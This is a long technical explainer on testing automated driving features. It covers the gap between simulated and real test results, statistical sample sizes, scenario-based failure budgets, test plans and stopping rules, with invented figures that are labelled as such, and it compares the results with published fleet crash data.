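Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both in one experiment. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the runs on three other platforms. One driving system was end-to-end and steered from camera images. The other was modular and detected obstacles with a depth sensor. On an easy course, neither failed on any platform. On the harder courses, the failures were:

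| Course and system | Real car | Software simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on a bend, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacle on a bend, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

In the first row, the simulation gave false alarms. The system was trained on real camera images, and it failed on both platforms that used simulated ones. The second row is more worrying, because the simulated car never failed on a course where the real one failed half the time. When the researchers gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs, so the failures came from detection errors that the simulated sensor did not make.

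Given the same throttle commands as the real car, the simulated car also travelled 30% too far. Its turning radius was 14% too small to the right and 45% too small to the left, probably because the model had been calibrated on right turns. Validating only on right turns would have missed most of the steering error. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed that error, but its braking distance was 5 cm too long on a real distance of 18 cm, while the simulator's was off by 2 cm.

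The experiment used a toy-sized car, and with so few runs, the difference between two and four failures in eight could easily be chance. But the pattern fits the reasoning behind the allocation of test 4, that real sensor data matter more than a real chassis when the sensors are in doubt.

Newer simulators try to close the gap in the images. Many use Gaussian splatting, which turns a recorded drive into a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. *DecoupleGS* (2026) compares four such simulators with real images, open-loop, using a research driving system called UniAD:

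| Source of the images | Average error of the planned path | Shortest time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0.76 m | 3.5 s |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 m | 3.3 s |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 m | 2.8 s |
| OASim | 1.02 m | 2.9 s |
| RealEngine | 1.15 m | 2.4 s |

The planner scored worse and appeared closer to danger with images from all four simulators than with real images. With a pass/fail limit of 3 s, it would pass on real images and fail on images from three of the four simulators. DecoupleGS came closest to the real-image results, but its developers ran the comparison. The test was also open-loop, so it does not show whether small errors build up once the planner's decisions move the car.

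*Cam2Sim* (2026) tested an end-to-end driving model in closed loop. It turns ordinary camera recordings into CARLA scenarios and replaces CARLA's graphics with splatted images. The model's behaviour was closer to its behaviour in the real reference runs with these images than with the standard graphics. The evaluation covered only one urban drive, so it provides little evidence about motorways.

Splatting works best near the path that the recording car took. If the feature brakes or swerves away from that path, the simulator has to draw views that no camera recorded. A learned world model, a neural network trained on driving video, can generate images for any path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compared the incident rates of several driving policies in such a model with their rates in NuRec, a simulator built from recordings. The policies ranked in the same order in both, which the paper calls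 direct evidence that the model is a faithful stand-in for the real world.

The evidence is less direct than that, because the reference was another simulator. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two software versions, but not to decide whether either one passes. If two versions crashed in 2% and 4% of simulated cut-ins and in 0.2% and 0.4% of real ones, the ranking would be right even though the simulated crash rates were ten times too high. A world model can also generate a plausible but wrong image, for instance by leaving out a motorcycle that a real camera would have shown.

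It is also unclear how well ISO/PAS 34506 suits these tools. Wayve, a self-driving company that helped write it, told Highways News it looks forward to the document covering the latest advances in simulation.

Researchers have been slow to connect image errors with test verdicts. Lambertenghi and colleagues analysed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the reality gap. Although 94% reported some validation or measurement, only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic an image looks can't show whether the feature would pass the same tests in simulation and in the real world.

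### Whether the planned test took place

A test run may differ from its specification even on the right platform. ISO 34505 provides for comparing the two after the run. The team needs tolerances for this comparison, and they have to be tight near the limit of a requirement.

Suppose a track test specifies a gap of 21 m at a closing speed of 50 km/h. After a half-second delay, avoiding contact takes braking of 6.9 m/s², just inside requirement E1's limit of 7 m/s². If the other car moves over late and the gap is 20 m, it takes 7.4 m/s², so E1 no longer applies and a collision would not violate it. Specifying a gap of 23 m avoids this. With tolerances of 1 m in the gap and 1 km/h in the closing speed, the braking needed never exceeds about 6.7 m/s², so E1 applies in every valid run.

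A run outside the tolerances is void for its test case, and the team has to repeat it. The team can still judge the recording against whichever requirement applies to the cut-in that occurred, and it should investigate any collision, even in a void run.

The decision to void a run must not depend on how the run ended, or an engineer may look for deviations only after a crash. A script can check the speeds, the gap and the other car's sideways movement until that car touches the lane marking, without access to later data. The test report should include the number of void runs. If a supplier voided 10 of 100 runs and those 10 included six of its eight collisions, an assessor should ask to see all 10.

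Sometimes the feature itself causes the deviation. It may detect the other car drifting and slow down before that car reaches the lane marking, so the gap is 28 m instead of the specified 25 m. Voiding every such run would keep only those in which the feature did not respond early. The team should record the early response as a result, then repeat the test with the other car waiting until the gap has shrunk to 25 m before crossing, so that the harder situation is tested too.

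Simulated runs also need a check that the simulation was valid for what happened in the run, which is a separate step in ISO 34505. The cut-in may match its specification, but if the feature brakes at 7.5 m/s² in a simulator validated up to 6 m/s², the result is outside the simulator's limit of use. Skoglund and colleagues recommend repeating tests that reach or approach such limits on a more reliable platform. The team can't identify all these cases in advance, because it doesn't know how hard the feature will brake until the run is over.

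## Writing the test plan: effort, schedule and when to stop

The motorway team now has requirements, scenarios, criteria and platforms. It has to decide how many runs are enough before it starts them, because a team that decides afterwards can always conclude that it ran enough. The number depends on the failure rate the company wants to demonstrate and how confident it wants to be.

### Three divided by the rate

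Suppose a feature fails r times per kilometre on average, and the failures are independent of each other. Its chance of driving d kilometres without a failure is e^(−r·d). If r is the highest rate the company would accept, the team wants a feature that bad to have only a 5% chance of getting through the test. It therefore solves e^(−r·d) = 0.05 for d:

d = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

To show a given average distance between failures with 95% confidence, a company has to test for three times that distance without a failure. The factor is 4.6 for 99% confidence and 1.1 for 67%, the level in the SOTIF standard's example. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, the standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level.

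In 2016 the American research organisation RAND used this kind of arithmetic to ask whether test driving could ever be enough. It started from the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes RAND's result that vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show the same rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

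Showing that a system is better than human drivers can take much longer, because the test has to separate two similar rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites estimates of 5 billion miles from RAND for a 20% improvement, 5 billion from Volvo for 50%, and 30 billion from Mobileye for 99.9%. It criticizes all three for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes.

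Suppose the motorway feature has a target of one failure per 10 million km, where a failure is a collision that the feature should have prevented. The team would need 30 million failure-free km. Twenty cars each covering 1,000 km a day would take just over four years, and the software would change many times in that time.

### From kilometres to cut-ins

Suppose that the feature meets a cut-in every 100 km, and that all the failures the target allows may happen in cut-ins. There are 100,000 cut-ins in 10 million km, so the feature may fail in one of every 100,000. By the same rule, 300,000 cut-ins without a failure are enough if the team samples each kind of cut-in as often as it occurs in real traffic. At 30 seconds each, they would take one computer 104 days, or 50 computers about two days.

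The 30 million km would also have contained 300,000 cut-ins, so the simulation saves time only by leaving out the uneventful driving between them.

The importance-sampling estimate of 2 crashes in 100,000 cut-ins is twice this target. A feature with that crash rate would have about a 0.2% chance of completing the sample without a failure, so the engineers should improve it before spending the computing time.

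The saving depends on several assumptions, the first being that the team has the right distributions. In the highD recordings a cut-in occurred every 13 km. At that rate, the system is allowed to fail in only about one cut-in in 770,000, which raises the required sample to 2.3 million cut-ins. If real drivers also leave shorter gaps than the fitted distribution predicts, the sample is too easy at any size.

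The simulator must also be valid for every cut-in in the sample. If it turns half of the real collisions into near misses, a feature that passes could be twice as dangerous as the team believes. The calculation also allots the whole target to cut-ins, so a feature that only just met the target on cut-ins and sometimes ran into stationary queues would miss it overall. If cut-ins may account for only a fifth of the target, the sample grows to 1.5 million, and the other scenarios need samples of their own.

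### When a good feature fails

A test that allows no failures is hard on good features too. The team can allow one or two failures if it runs more cut-ins. A feature exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each of these tests:

| Failures allowed | Cut-ins needed | Chance of passing if the feature is three times better than the limit | Ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 37% | 74% |
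| 1 | 474,000 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 65% | 97% |

The team has to choose a row in advance. Suppose it plans for no failures, sees one, and then extends the test to 474,000 cut-ins. A feature whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has a second way to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes a stricter procedure for a failure-free test. After a failure, the engineers change the system if the failure is severe enough to require it, and the count restarts from zero.

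### Ten ways to need less driving

Engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental wrote that review, and Continental funded the work. It covers ten ways to reduce the road driving needed to show residual risk, with automatic emergency braking as its main example. The engineers acknowledge that their ratings are subjective.

| Method | How it reduces the effort | Main weakness |
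|---|---|---|
| Count harm, not every error | Allows more errors, since most hurt nobody | The chance of harm may depend on the system itself |
| Separate trigger and response | Measures how often a situation occurs, then how often the system fails in it | Figures from an older system may not apply |
| Independent channels | Tests camera and radar separately | A shared weakness invalidates the result |
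| Lower confidence | Shortens the distance directly | Hard to justify |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates the data as they arrive | Cutting the minimum distance means rejecting many good systems |
| Bayesian statistics | Starts from knowledge of earlier products | Nobody has a standard way to express that knowledge |
| Difficult routes | Produces more failures per kilometre | Nobody has shown how to convert the result to ordinary driving |
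| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses to collisions | The result depends on the measure of nearness |
| Replayed recordings | Runs new software on old drives | New sensors need new recordings |
| Scenario-based testing | Skips uneventful driving | There is no agreed level of sufficient coverage |

The first method can greatly reduce the test distance. Suppose the feature sometimes brakes for no reason, and the limit is one resulting rear-end collision per 10 million km. With invented figures, a car is close behind in one case out of ten, and its driver fails to stop in one out of 20 of those cases. The feature may then brake needlessly once per 50,000 km, which takes 150,000 failure-free km to show instead of 30 million. If it brakes needlessly mainly in dense traffic, a car will be close behind much more often than one time in ten, and the limit of once per 50,000 km will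 be too lenient.

The cut-in calculation uses the second method. Strictly, the frequency of cut-ins is also an estimate, so the error probabilities of the two estimates add up. To keep 95% confidence overall, the team could establish each estimate at 97.5% confidence, which raises the sample from 300,000 to about 370,000.

In theory, independent channels reduce the number of tests the most. If the camera and the radar each miss one car in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both miss the same car once in a million. The team could show this with 3,000 tests of each sensor instead of three million of the pair. But spray from a lorry can weaken both at once, and engineers need to know how the system works internally to find such shared weaknesses.

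Sequential testing is mainly useful because testing can continue after a failure. To shorten the minimum distance at 99% confidence, planners would have to accept a chance of over 90% of rejecting a system that is good enough.

Bayesian methods start with an assumption about the failure rate, called a prior, and update it with test data. One common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to low failure rates. Using it would cut the motorway feature's test distance from 30 million km to about 19 million without any new evidence about the feature. The review recommends a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely until engineers agree on how to include earlier knowledge.

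Extreme value analysis estimates collision rates by fitting a curve to the closest near misses and extending it to a distance of zero. In studies of ordinary driving, the estimates were consistent with traffic statistics and required far less driving than the failure-free rule does, but they varied considerably with the measure of nearness.

None of the ten can fully replace road driving, and none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. For Level 3 systems, the review quotes a draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests about as much road testing as for current Level 2 systems. That much driving is achievable, but it is far too little to demonstrate a rate such as one failure per 10 million km, so the rest of the safety argument has to be based on scenarios.

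### Adding up the scenarios

To get from separate scenarios to the whole ODD, the team needs each scenario's failure rate and how often it occurs. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the probability that the system fails in a randomly chosen scenario as the sum, over all scenario types, of each type's share of real driving times its failure probability. They note that 100% coverage does not provide this figure. In an invented budget for the motorway feature, the sum over 10 million km might look like this:

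| Scenario type | Encounters | Failure rate to show | Failures allowed | Failure-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.5 | 600,000 |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 300,000 |
| Stationary queue ahead | 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 0.1 | 150,000 |
| Everything else | Unknown | None | 0.2 | None |

The first three rows need just over a million runs, which would take 50 computers about a week. If the team shows each rate with 95% confidence, it can be at least 85% confident that all three hold. The last row is a guess that a company can support with road driving and analysis, but not with more runs in the other rows.

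The EU guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues lists three possible approaches. The first is weighted simulation of this kind. The second is to run the current software on complete recordings of earlier trips and estimate the collisions that would have happened. The third uses only road tests and splits a failure into the individual errors that must coincide to cause it. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding residual risks can lead to wrong conclusions, and they recommend combining the figures with qualitative arguments.

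Zhao and colleagues also examined whether scenario tests find more of the important faults than random driving does, and found no general answer. Take 10,000 tests and 100 types of scenario, with each type getting 100 tests. The alternative is to draw the 10,000 at random from real traffic. With invented faults, the chances of finding them are:

| | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving taken up by the affected scenario type | 0.1% | 20% |
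| Share of those scenarios in which the fault appears | 2% | 0.2% |
| Chance of finding it with equal tests per type | 87% | 18% |
| Chance of finding it with random tests | 18% | 98% |

The scenario tests would probably miss fault B, which causes 20 times as many failures on the road as fault A. A plan should therefore give common scenarios more tests than rare ones, even if the rare ones look more dangerous.

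The same paper proposes a way to check a simulator's failure rate against the rate on the road. In its example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants to be 95% sure that the two rates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but these data give only 83% confidence. Doubling the simulated runs raises the confidence to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and meets the 95% target.

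The check works for near misses because they are common. If the true crash rate were 1 in 100,000, both the 500 road scenarios and the 2,000 simulated ones would almost certainly contain no crashes, even if the simulator were poor. The rates can also match when the failures behind them differ, so Zhao and colleagues also want evidence about the simulator's physics.

### What the plan contains

All this goes into a document that people can schedule and an assessor can read. An invented plan for the motorway feature has five stages:

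| Stage | Objective | Entry criteria | Effort | Exit criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulator check | Find where simulated and real braking agree | Track car and its recording equipment work | 60 track runs; 6 people, 4 weeks | Engineers have signed the simulator's limits of use |
| 2. Search | Find faults and fill the cut-in grid | Stage 1 complete | 100,000 simulated runs; 3 people, 6 weeks | Every required cell has its runs, and every failure has an explanation |
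| 3. Bench and track | Test radar loss, wet roads, low sun and takeover requests | No unresolved failure in simulation | 400 runs; 8 people, 8 weeks | The feature meets each requirement in valid runs |
| 4. Final sample | Show the failure rates in the budget | Stages 2 and 3 complete; software frozen | 1.05 million simulated runs; 50 computers, 8 days | No failures |
| 5. Road driving | Look for missing situations and check their frequencies | Stage 4 complete; trained safety drivers | 500,000 km; 20 cars, 5 weeks | Frequencies match the budget, and the team has tested every new situation |

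The final sample comes late because the team must repeat it after any change to the software, including fixes from the track tests. Stage 5 may reveal a fault too, so the schedule should allow for at least two passes through stages 2 to 4. The team also needs recordings from earlier road driving, since the sample depends on their distributions.

The low-sun tests depend on the weather and the hour, so the team has to book the track months ahead and keep spare days. Computing time is easier to estimate, but the estimate assumes short events. *TeraSim* (2025), a system that simulates whole stretches of traffic, took 936 hours on several 36-core cloud machines to run about 6,000 episodes, an average of more than nine minutes each. At that rate, the final sample would take over 18 years on the same machines.

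Staff time is often the tightest limit. Someone has to prepare the cars, review failures and judge the runs that no pass/fail threshold covers. If 1% of the 100,000 search runs each need ten minutes of a person's time, that is 167 hours, or more than four weeks for one reviewer.

### How nine companies do it

Published accounts of real plans are rare. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium. Most of the companies were large, and five make motor vehicles. Seven of the nine practitioners were contacts of the researchers, who did not inspect any company's tests, so the study is better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

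The nine plan testing around the function, its requirements and ODD, the data they have and how mature the system is, and none described a fixed sequence for every system. Nearly all combine simulation, hardware benches and vehicles, and they go back to earlier platforms when the software changes.

Their reasons for stopping vary more. Some use coverage and performance measures, and one checks results against requirements set before the campaign. Two rely partly on engineering experience where the measures give no clear answer, and two said time and resources influence how much they test. One described releasing in phases, each with a mileage target. Another treats certification tests as a minimum and human crash statistics as a higher standard.

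Song and colleagues list 13 problems. Several affect a schedule directly:

- Vehicles need cameras, positioning equipment and access to internal signals before the first full-vehicle test.
- Unstable software interrupts test sessions and forces restarts.
- Some critical failures appear only occasionally, and nobody can reproduce them.
- Logs from cars in another country may be hard to obtain because of rules on cross-border data.

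The interviewees had practical remedies for some problems, such as using road data to extend a scenario collection. They reported no generally effective way to handle failures they can't reproduce, decide what is safe enough, or argue that learned systems are safe.

The researchers combined the answers into a six-stage framework that runs from the safety claim to feedback from deployed vehicles. The most useful part for a test plan is a set of checks between testing and release, such as whether the scenarios are good enough, whether the simulator suits the purpose, and whether the deployed software matches what the team tested. No company has yet tried the whole framework.

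### When to stop

Zhao and colleagues argue that the stopping rule should depend on the residual risk that assessors are willing to accept. Companies use other rules too, and the motorway team could reach very different conclusions with each:

| Rule | The team stops when | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage reached | Each of the 2,944 cut-in cells has ten valid runs | The runs don't show how often the feature fails in traffic |
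| Risk bound met | The final sample contains no failures | The distributions, simulator or list of scenarios may be wrong |
| No new failure types | The last 500 failures all fit known types | The search may be repeating itself |
| Money spent | The budget or the schedule runs out | The stopping point has nothing to do with safety |

Full coverage does not always rule out a large risk. Ten runs in every cell make 29,440 runs. Even if the team had drawn them at random from real traffic, passing them all would show only that the feature fails less than once in about 9,800 cut-ins. The invented target of one failure in 100,000 cut-ins is about ten times stricter.

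The third rule works only if the search is still exploring. The stress-testing agent in the lorry study produced many collisions with similar patterns, so a team that relied on it alone would soon have stopped seeing new types of collision. A search can also keep finding faults for years without making the roads noticeably safer, if each fault would very rarely cause a failure. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation.

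Test budgets often run out, so the plan should state what happens if they do. If the budget ends after 100,000 failure-free cut-ins, the team has shown only that the failure rate is below 3 in 100,000, a bound three times the target. The team could delay the release, or lower the feature's top speed and run a new sample for the smaller ODD, but it should not relax the target to fit the evidence.

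The most defensible plan bases the release decision on the risk bound, and starts the final sample only once coverage is sufficient and no failures remain unexplained. Coverage then helps show that the scenario list is broad, and the sample provides the rate.

Regulators are leaving this choice to manufacturers. On 30 April 2026 the European Commission proposed new guidance on paragraph 7.3.2.14 of the UN rules, which covers tests of the fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the revised text no longer refers to numbers of users or statistical methods for setting sample sizes. It defines "sufficient" by the scope of the tests, and encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify how many it ran.

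Some flexibility makes sense, because a shuttle and a motorway feature need different fallback tests. But the Level 3 handover depends on people, and small samples are most tempting in tests that involve people. If 59 users all take over in time, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than one user in 20 would fail to. If it tests only ten and they all succeed, it can only rule out failure rates above about one in four with the same confidence. An assessor can still ask for this calculation as part of the justification.

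### Testing again after an update

Like a coverage figure, a failure-free sample counts for only one version of the software. How much the team repeats after an update depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New braking settings | Regression tests and the final sample |
| Retrained perception network | Also replayed recordings, and track tests with spray and low sun |
| New front radar | Also the simulator check, bench tests and new road recordings |
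| New tyre model in the simulator | The simulator check, then the simulated tests that depend on tyre grip |
| Launch in another country | Traffic recordings, requirements and the failure budget |

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* supports distinguishing software changes from hardware changes. If the replay is valid, a company can run new software on old recordings instead of carrying out another road campaign. A change to the sensors, even to where they sit on the car, can alter what they detect, so that the old recordings no longer represent the vehicle. The review found a 2021 press release about a system that converts old recordings to imitate new sensors, but no scientific evidence on how well it works. Traffic also changes, which makes old recordings less representative each year.

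The team should draw a new final sample for each release. Otherwise the engineers could fix the failures in the old sample until the feature passes, and the pass would prove little about other cut-ins. Even with new samples, if a company tests ten versions that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The plan should therefore require a record of every attempt, including the failed ones.

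### What deployed fleets show

Crash rates after release are an independent check on all this work. The largest public record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance RAND calculated in 2016, although Waymo covered it with many versions of its software. Waymo estimates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (a 95% reduction), and 841 fewer with any injury (82%).

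*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also finds a lower crash rate for Waymo, but the difference is smaller. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% below that of human drivers in the same places, based on 64 crashes. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

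Insurance claims data don't depend on whether anyone calls the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with newer cars that have driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Together these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the city streets where they operate.

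They show much less about the rest of the industry because only Waymo provides its driverless miles, as IIHS points out. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated the total distance for all American companies, which gave 9.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. However, the 2025 mileage is extrapolated from Waymo's announcements, and federal reporting rules were loosened in June 2025, so part of the fall may come from fewer reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage. This can show that a type is unusually common among a company's crashes, but not that the company's cars crash often.

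For the motorway feature, the fleet data are of limited use because Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways and IIHS describes Level 3 vehicles as very rare. Waymo's results by crash type are still relevant. Its injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark, but its rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below. A cut-in on a motorway usually risks a rear-end collision, and the feature can't prevent all of these because sometimes the car behind is at fault.

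No published study appears to have checked a company's scenario-based estimates against its fleet's later crash rate. Waymo describes its published figures as retrospective and judges readiness for release separately, in its safety case. There is therefore good evidence that one fleet drives safely, but hardly any evidence on whether scenario tests predicted that result.

The comparison would be simple. Suppose tests indicate that the motorway feature meets its target of one preventable collision per 10 million km, and its fleet then drives 100 million km. The company should expect no more than about ten collisions of this kind, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 17. If there were 25, the distributions, the simulator or the list of scenarios would be wrong, and the types of collision would help identify which. If there were only three, the company would have its first real evidence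 that the method works.

European law already requires something similar for fully automated vehicles. As Ciuffo and colleagues explain, the manufacturer must report every year to the authority that approved the vehicle and show that its performance on the road is consistent with the safety assessment made before launch. The authority shares the report with other authorities and the Commission, but the rules quoted in the guidance do not require anyone to publish it.
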